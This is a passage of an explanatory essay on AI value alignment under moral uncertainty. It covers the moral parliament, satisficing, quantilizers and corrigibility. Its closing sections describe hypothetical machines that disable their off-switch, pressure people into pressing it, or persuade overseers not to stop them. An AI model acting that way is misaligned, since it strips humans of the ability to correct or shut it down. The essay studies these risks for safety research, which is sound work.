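Converting the galaxy has 10^19 times the expected value of keeping the reserve, even though the programmer is almost certain that hedonism is false. The machine would keep the reserve only if the credence in hedonism were below 10^−21, so for practical purposes the programmer has still given it hedonism to enforce.

Shulman and Bostrom warn that, depending on how one handles moral uncertainty, the best act may be to give all resources to super-beneficiaries, even if that is probably not the best use of them. They find it more plausible to set some resources aside for existing humans.

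The calculation assumes that the two theories share a scale, so that one unit of value means the same in both. It is not obvious that they do. Multiplying all of a theory's values by the same positive number doesn't change what the theory recommends, so a hedonist could score each happy being as 1 or as 10^−45 and give the same advice. The choice of number matters only when someone adds the two theories' values together. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same difficulty in comparing the strength of different individuals' preferences.

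A programmer could rescale the theories so that the best available act under each scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Converting the Milky Way then has an expected value of 0.01 and keeping it has an expected value of about 0.99, so the machine keeps the reserve. But the scores depend on which acts are on the list. Suppose someone adds the option of filling the galaxy with 10^45 beings in agony, which is worth −10^45 on hedonism's original scale. The reserve's rescaled score under hedonism rises from 0 to about 0.5. The hedonist now seems to have half as much at stake in whether the galaxy is saved or converted, because of an option that nobody would choose.

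Rescaling also gives every theory the same weight per point of credence, so a theory concerned only with table manners would count as much as an equally credible one concerned with torture. Shulman and Bostrom raise a similar objection to methods that weigh individuals equally, since these can give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind.

### A parliament of theories

In 2009 Bostrom outlined a method, developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, that avoids adding up values across theories. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely we think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote. Delegates whose theory gives one issue enormous weight can give way on other issues in return for support on that one, but they can't gain extra votes by announcing that 10^45 lives are at stake.

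An ordinary majority vote would let the delegates of any theory with 51% of the seats ignore the rest. Bostrom therefore suggested that the delegates should bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each proposal's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. They never learn that the parliament in fact always adopts the proposal with the most votes, which avoids a random result.

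Suppose 99 of 100 delegates represent the human-centred theory and one is a hedonist. If they fail to reach a deal, there is a 99% chance that humans get the whole universe and a 1% chance that everything becomes hedonium. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human-centred delegates expect 0.99 and the hedonist expects 0.01. The hedonist proposes giving humans the Milky Way and half of the other galaxies. Humans can do nearly everything they care about with half the universe, so their delegates score this at, say, 0.999, while the hedonist scores it at about 0.5. All the delegates prefer this deal to the lottery. No humans die under it, and the hedonist gets about half the universe with only 1% of the votes.

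The parliament therefore prevents the takeover in the table above, but only when the delegates have something to trade. If the other 99 delegates also represented theories on which more is always better, they would lose about as much as the hedonist gained and would refuse. Forethought notes that the outcome of any bargain also depends on how much power each party has and what happens if they fail to agree. The parliament's designer would have to choose both, and would also have to prevent delegates from gaining concessions by threatening to vote for whatever their opponents hate most.

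Nobody has turned the parliament into a complete procedure that a machine could follow for every decision. A literal genie would need exact rules for how the imaginary delegates bargain, and different rules could lead to very different universes. If the genie held one session and enforced the result for ever, it could not take account of anything learned about morality afterwards. If it let the credences change with new arguments, theories could gain or lose seats, but the genie itself would probably judge those arguments. Eckersley wanted an uncertain machine to consult a human supervisor, partly to avoid relying on the machine's judgement alone.

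### Doing less than the maximum

The approaches so far change what the machine aims for. Another approach keeps an ordinary objective but limits how far the machine pursues it.

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In the universe of 100 units, a programmer could tell the machine to accept any plan that produces at least 50 units of pleasure. A hundred humans produce exactly 50, so a universe full of people is now acceptable. But 500 tiny minds also produce 50, using only 5 units of resources, and killing everyone to fill the universe with tiny minds produces more than 50. The machine may accept any of these plans, and the instruction gives it no reason to choose the one with people.

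The programmer could make the instruction worse by trying to make it more reliable. If the machine must make it as likely as possible that pleasure reaches 50 units, it is again maximising something, in this case a probability, so it will build extra tiny minds in case some fail. Bostrom gives the example of a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. It can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to recount them.

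Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser needs a baseline, a way of generating plans that people consider fairly safe, such as imitating what a human planner would suggest. It ranks the plans by how well they score on the objective, keeps the best fraction *q* of them, and picks one of these at random, weighted by how likely the baseline was to generate it. If *q* is 1, the machine imitates the baseline, and as *q* gets closer to 0, it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

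The advantage is a guarantee that expected harm of any kind, including kinds nobody thought to mention in the objective, is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the baseline. This holds because no plan can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the baseline.

In the earlier example of a million plans, 100 terrible ones shared the top score with ten excellent ones, so an optimiser would probably choose a terrible plan. If the baseline makes all the plans equally likely, a quantiliser with *q* set to 1% picks at random from the best 10,000, so its chance of choosing a terrible one is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The baseline's chance was 0.01%, so the risk is a hundred times higher, which is exactly the limit. The quantiliser has only a 0.1% chance of choosing an excellent plan, and will usually choose one that is merely very good.

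A 1% risk of choosing a terrible plan might be tolerable once. If the machine makes a thousand independent choices, each with that risk, its chance of avoiding every terrible plan falls to about 0.004%. Someone who drew from the baseline a thousand times would have about a 90% chance of avoiding them all. The quantiliser is therefore best suited to small numbers of limited tasks.

A quantiliser also depends on a safe baseline, which is much easier to find for designing a bridge than for rearranging the universe. Nobody has ever rearranged the universe, so there are no ordinary plans to imitate. If people who wrote plans for the genie produced a disastrous one only 1% of the time, a quantiliser with *q* at 1% would offer no protection, because it can multiply that chance by up to a hundred, making disaster certain. Thoughtful people wrote most of the theories in the earlier tests, and a literal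 genie could have caused a disaster with nearly all of them.

### Accepting correction

The most dangerous part of this arrangement may be that nobody can amend the machine's instructions. If people could stop the machine and correct it, they could survive a bad first choice. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that people need not build an ideal machine if they can build a reliable one that can recognise its own failings.

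A machine with a fixed goal has no reason to allow this. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to make preserving ecosystems its goal instead. If it refuses, the captor will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser agrees, because giving up its goal will lead to more paperclips. People could not make the genie such an offer, since it is unstoppable and can achieve its goal without them.

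Without such an offer, a pure paperclip maximiser would not switch just because the other goal was worthier. Builders who want a machine to accept correction must therefore design it to do so from the beginning.

Keeping a machine open to correction is harder than adding an off switch. A machine that expects 1,000 units of value if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off has a reason to disable the switch. If the programmer awards it 1,001 units for being off, it has a reason to frighten people into pressing the switch. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined a method that makes the two amounts equal, so that the machine gains nothing by preventing or provoking a shutdown. But such a machine also has no reason to repair the switch or to put one in the next machine it builds. The researchers concluded that no existing proposal met all the conditions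 they wanted.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argue that a machine that is unsure what people want could have a reason to let them stop it. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of benefiting people by 10 units and a 20% chance of harming them by 30. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. If the machine first lets people review the plan, and they stop it whenever it would harm them, the expected value rises to 8.

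The gain depends on the machine staying uncertain and on people judging well. If the machine becomes 99.9% sure that the plan is good, letting people check adds only 0.03 units, and a short delay might lose more than that. People could also press the switch by mistake, or a persuasive machine could talk them out of pressing it, which would be easy for one as capable as the genie.

People might also use a correctable machine to put off the larger decision. Baum and Owe mention two such proposals. In Ben Goertzel's "AI nanny", a machine guides humanity while it considers what to do with the cosmos, and in Ord's "long reflection", people consider the question themselves. Baum and Owe don't assess either proposal, but they warn that people may never reach a definitive answer and may eventually have to act on their best guess. Until then, somebody must control the machine, and Forethought warns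 that if only a few people hold power, they may not include anyone with the best moral views. A correctable machine would let people fix a mistake in its first instructions, but it would also obey whoever gained the authority to change them.
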